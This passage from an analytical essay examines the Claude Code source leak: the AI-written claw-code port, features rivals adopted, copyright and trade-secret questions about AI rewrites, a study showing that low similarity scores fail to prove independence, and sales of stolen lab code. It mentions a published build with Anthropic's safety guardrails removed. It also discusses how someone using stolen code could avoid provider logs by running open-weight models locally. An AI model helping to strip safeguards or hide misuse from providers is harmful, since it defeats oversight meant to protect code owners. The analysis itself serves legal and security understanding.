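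Two days later, claw-code's *Parity Status* (2026) counted 40 tools and 48,599 lines of Rust, less than a tenth as many lines as the original. Claude Code had just over 40 tools, so by that count the port had almost matched it in four days. But the tool for asking the user a question returned only a placeholder, and several others were approximations. The shell command tool had one module, compared with 18 in the original. The developers tested the whole program using ten scripted conversations with a simulated model, whereas Bun's port had to pass more than a million checks.

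The Rust version became a program that people could build and use. But by the middle of the year, the developers of Claw Code were describing it as "closer to a museum exhibit than a product pitch" and directing people to two other tools for real work. It had more than 193,000 stars in June, according to ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026). Stars measure attention, and some of the earliest may have been for the leaked code, which Jin's repository at first contained, rather than for the port.

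The project is therefore poor evidence that an agent can reproduce a large product overnight. It is also poor evidence that more effort would fail, since Jin spent only a night on the Python version, far less than the Bun port took. The people working on claw-code could also run the real Claude Code and see within seconds how a feature should behave, an advantage that someone with stolen training code would lack.

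A smaller case is better evidence that assistants can replace a codebase's original developers. Claude Code had a fault that made it use far too many tokens, and a Reddit user reported using Codex on the leaked source to find the cause and fix it. If the report is accurate, an outsider using an agent understood and changed the code without Anthropic's help. According to Engineer's Codex, someone else published a version with Anthropic's usage tracking and safety guardrails removed and the unreleased features switched on.

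People can also search leaked or stolen source code for security flaws. The security firm Straiker published an analysis of weaknesses in how Claude Code handles context, along with possible fixes. Defenders can search publicly leaked code at the same time as attackers, but after a secret theft only the thief and the owner have the code, and the owner may not know that anyone else is looking.

### What rivals adopted

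Axios predicted that the leak would give every competitor "a free engineering education". *Harness Engineering: Anatomy, Architecture, and Evolution of Coding Agents* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) provides some evidence on this. It examines the source code of eleven agents and compares versions from April and July 2026 for eight of them.

Rivals copied a good deal from Claude Code between April and July. Codex gave its hooks the same event names, and OpenHands adopted Claude Code's plugin format. User-written hooks were a distinctive feature of Claude Code in April, but by July nine of the eleven agents had them. The number of agents that load a tool's description only when the model needs it rose from one to three.

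Barbaste and colleagues don't attribute these changes to the leak, and most of the changes could have been made without it. People who write hooks and plugins for Claude Code have to know the names and formats, so these were never secret. Copying them makes it easier for customers to switch. Codex can also import a user's saved Claude Code sessions and settings.

A better candidate is the way Claude Code divides its instructions to the model. The part that stays the same comes first, so the provider can store its processed form instead of processing it again at every step. Engineers noticed this boundary in the leaked source, and OpenHands had adopted it by July. But Anthropic's engineers had already discussed the technique in public, so OpenHands' developers could have learned it that way.

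Similar features can also appear soon after a leak by coincidence. CoderLegion's *Will AI "dreaming" become a trend?* notes that OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, released a feature called Dreaming on 5 April. It tidies the assistant's memory in the background, much like autoDream, an unreleased feature in the leaked code. However, *OpenClaw 4.5–4.12* (2026) traces an experimental version to release 3.28, which came out on 28 March, three days before the leak. The site may not be official, but if its account is right, OpenClaw's developers did not take the idea from the leak.

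The comparison also misses anything that rivals copied in the first days, because the April versions date from after the leak. Developers were borrowing from open-source agents too. Comments in the code of Hermes, for example, credit ideas to Codex, OpenCode and others. Techniques were already spreading quickly between these products, so the leak's contribution is hard to isolate and probably modest. Training methods spread less freely because laboratories keep them secret, so a leak of training code could matter much more.

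### Whether an AI rewrite escapes the law

Anthropic used copyright notices to take down direct copies of Claude Code, but according to *Vibe Coding*, the AI rewrites stayed up. Jin had started the port, claw-code, partly out of fear of legal action. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, argued that copyright probably doesn't apply to a rewrite in another language, and that agents now make one trivial to produce. He also doubted that Anthropic would want the publicity of suing an open-source project. Anthropic's decision to leave claw-code alone therefore doesn't settle whether the port was lawful.

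Copyright protects the way a program is written, not what it does. Companies that want to copy a program's function have traditionally used a "clean room", in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from that specification. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, an American court accepted a rewrite made this way. Before comparing the two programs, the court excluded everything dictated by efficiency or outside constraints.

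Jin called claw-code a clean-room rewrite, but the new code was not written separately from the original. By Jin's own account, Codex began by reading the structure of the original, and the project kept a copy of the leaked code for comparison. As of August 2026, no court had ruled on whether code counts as independent if an AI system wrote it with access to the original.

People disagree about AI rewrites even when the original code is public. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file is encoded, released a version rewritten with an AI agent. The old licence required anyone who distributed a modified version to keep it under the same terms, and the new one did not. The original author objected that people who had seen the old code were still bound by its licence. Zoë Kooyman, who heads the Free Software Foundation, argued that a rewrite can't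 be "clean" if the model has already taken in the original. antirez, who created the Redis database, replied that a clean room was only ever a way to produce good evidence for court, and that a rewrite should be judged by whether it copies protected expression.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) takes a middle position. A rewrite that shares very little text with the original can still infringe if its structure is too similar, and American courts haven't settled how to separate function from expression. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) likewise expects courts to decide case by case.

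Chardet's maintainer had offered as evidence that JPlag, a tool that detects copied code, found at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and the previous one. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a score proves in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*. They had agents with access to the original code produce 69 rewrites of six open-source Python projects, and nobody edited the results by hand.

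In the first part, five agents each rewrote one project of 5,787 lines in three ways. The initial rewrite took a median of 18 minutes, and all 15 versions passed a fixed set of behaviour tests after the agents repaired them. In the second part, the researchers asked three agents to completely reorganise each of the six projects, three times each. Of these 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% similarity, and 34 of the 42 also passed the tests. The tests ran only 20% to 58% of the lines in the originals, so a version that passed could still have behaved differently where the original code was not tested.

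A low score is therefore weak evidence that somebody worked independently. Suppose a court starts out thinking it equally likely that a program is independent and that an agent rewrote it from the original. Suppose also that truly independent programs always score below 25%. Since 78% of the rewrites did too, a low score raises the probability of independence only from 50% to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.78) ≈ 56%

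The score also varied largely by chance, with 61% of the variation arising between repeated runs of the same task by the same agent and less than 1% from the choice of agent. Moumoula and colleagues also looked for other traces of the original, such as distinctive constants and the outside libraries it used. The rewrites contained about half of these traces, but so did programs the researchers had written independently for the same purpose. The code alone may not show where it came from, so an owner who suspects that a rival's system began as stolen code may need evidence of the theft itself, such as access records.

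It is also uncertain whether Anthropic holds copyright in all of Claude Code. American copyright law requires a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to that rule. Venable advises that code written largely by AI isn't protected, although a person's selection, arrangement and editing of it may be. Cherny has said that Claude Code wrote all his recent contributions, which could weaken Anthropic's claim, though records of the engineers' design decisions could support it.

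Anthropic's position is also awkward because it persuaded a court in 2025 that training Claude on copyrighted books was fair use. *When AI-Written Code Gets Rewritten by AI* argues that others could use the same reasoning to defend AI rewrites of Anthropic's code. The article acknowledges that the two situations differ, because a port of Claude Code competes directly with the original, while a chatbot doesn't replace the books it learned from.

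Trade-secret law is more relevant to stolen training code. It protects information rather than wording, so translating a stolen method into another programming language doesn't make it lawful to use. The law lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, and *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* finds few legal obstacles to doing this with AI. People who use stolen files have no such freedom. But the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and Venable warns that wide disclosure can end the protection. After Claude Code's source had spread to thousands of repositories, Anthropic would have found it hard to argue that it was still secret. A laboratory has a much stronger case if one thief has quietly copied its training code, provided it can find the thief and a court with jurisdiction over them.

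### Stolen code offered for sale

Deliberate thefts are closer to the central question, but much less is known about what became of the code. In May 2026, thieves took about 450 repositories from the French AI laboratory Mistral and offered them for $25,000. Mistral described the code as non-core. When a new offer appeared in September, Mistral denied another breach. Sellers wanted at least $50,000 for about 3,800 repositories stolen separately from GitHub.

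These prices are very low. Mistral's repositories would have cost about $56 each and GitHub's about $13. At the rate used earlier, $25,000 pays for roughly one month of a programmer's work, and no laboratory could write 450 useful repositories in that time. The low prices may mean that stolen code is worth very little, even now that buyers have AI assistants to help them read it.

But an asking price is weak evidence of value. The seller may never find a buyer, or may settle for less. Thieves can also sell the same files many times, so the price of one copy may be a small fraction of what the code is worth to all its buyers combined. They may want money quickly, or hope that the owner will pay to keep the files private. The laboratories that could gain most from a rival's training code also risk the most if they are caught buying it, which leaves buyers who can do less with it.

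Buyers also can't inspect everything before they pay, because a seller who showed them the valuable parts would have given those parts away. Let V be what a useful secret would save the buyer, q the chance that the files contain it, H the cost of searching and testing them, and R the cost of the legal risk. The most a buyer should pay is

P = qV − H − R

Suppose a secret would save the buyer $10 million, but there is only a 2% chance that the files contain it. If searching and testing cost $125,000 and the legal risk is equivalent to $50,000, the buyer should pay no more than $25,000. The price would be the same for files that were certain to save the buyer $200,000, so it doesn't show whether the files offer a small chance of a large saving or a guaranteed modest one.

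If coding agents cut the cost of searching and testing to $25,000, the same buyer could pay up to $125,000. Rising prices for comparable codebases would be some evidence that assistants make stolen code more valuable. Two offers made in the same year, of very different collections, can't show such a trend.

If the code was non-core, as Mistral said, that would also explain a low price. But Mistral had an interest in playing down the loss, and the sellers had an interest in exaggerating what they held. Even if Mistral's description is accurate, the 450 repositories could include scripts or settings that reveal something about the company's methods. The number of repositories is no guide to how much they reveal, because one may hold an entire training system and another a few lines of documentation.

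If Mistral was also right that nobody had broken in again, the September seller may have been reoffering the files from May, or offering files that weren't what the seller claimed. None of these offers shows that a buyer got the code to run, ported it or used it to train a model. A buyer who did would have good reason to stay silent, so the lack of a known success is weak evidence that none has occurred. The owner might never notice either, since it can't tell from outside whether a rival improved its data filter with a stolen technique or one the rival discovered itself.

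### Which assistants a thief can use

Jin and the Reddit user who fixed the token fault both used Codex, a hosted assistant, to work on the leaked source, and both described the work publicly. A hosted assistant's model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can record requests, refuse them and close the user's account. Neither user mentioned a refusal, which is unsurprising because stolen code looks like any other private code.

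The provider's records are a greater danger to the thief than a refusal, because they may survive long after the work is finished and investigators can ask for them once a theft comes to light. If the code was stolen from an AI laboratory, the provider may be the victim. Someone who asked Claude to explain Anthropic's training code, for example, would be sending the stolen files back to Anthropic, which could recognise them more easily than anyone else. Providers also have ways to control which programs connect to their models. Engineer's Codex found that Claude Code can attach a computed value to each request, which lets Anthropic check that the request came from the genuine program.

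A thief can avoid this exposure by running an open-weight model on their own machines, but running a large model takes enough suitable chips. A rival laboratory would have them, but a small criminal group might not. If the thief pays another company to run the model, that company may also be able to see the files or keep records.

Users who choose this privacy get weaker help. In the tests described earlier, open-weight models came much closer to the best hosted ones at answering questions about a repository than at making difficult changes.

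With the FrontierCode 2.0 scores as success rates (49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 17.7% for the open-weight Kimi K3), the earlier calculation for an eight-hour change gives a saving of about 2.9 hours with Fable 5.2 and 0.4 hours with Kimi K3. Both figures are probably too low, because a thief can accept many changes that a project's maintainers would reject. But they suggest that an open-weight model may lose most of its benefit on the hardest work, even though it remains nearly as good at explaining the code.

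On small projects, the choice of model may hardly matter. Moumoula and colleagues used five models in the first part of their experiment, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. All of DeepSeek's rewrites passed the tests, as did all of the hosted models' rewrites. However, the hosted models included cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, so the comparison doesn't show how DeepSeek would do against the best models. A project of a few thousand lines is also far smaller than an AI laboratory's codebase.

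A better harness could narrow the gap, since the same model can do much better in one harness than in another, as GPT-5.4 did on CORE-Bench. Engineer's Codex suggested that DeepSeek's models might write better code inside a harness like Claude Code's. The longest Reddit discussion of the leak was among people who run open-weight models themselves, and Claw Code can connect to such models. The leak may therefore have slightly improved the tools available to someone who has stolen a different codebase and wants to keep it off other companies' servers.
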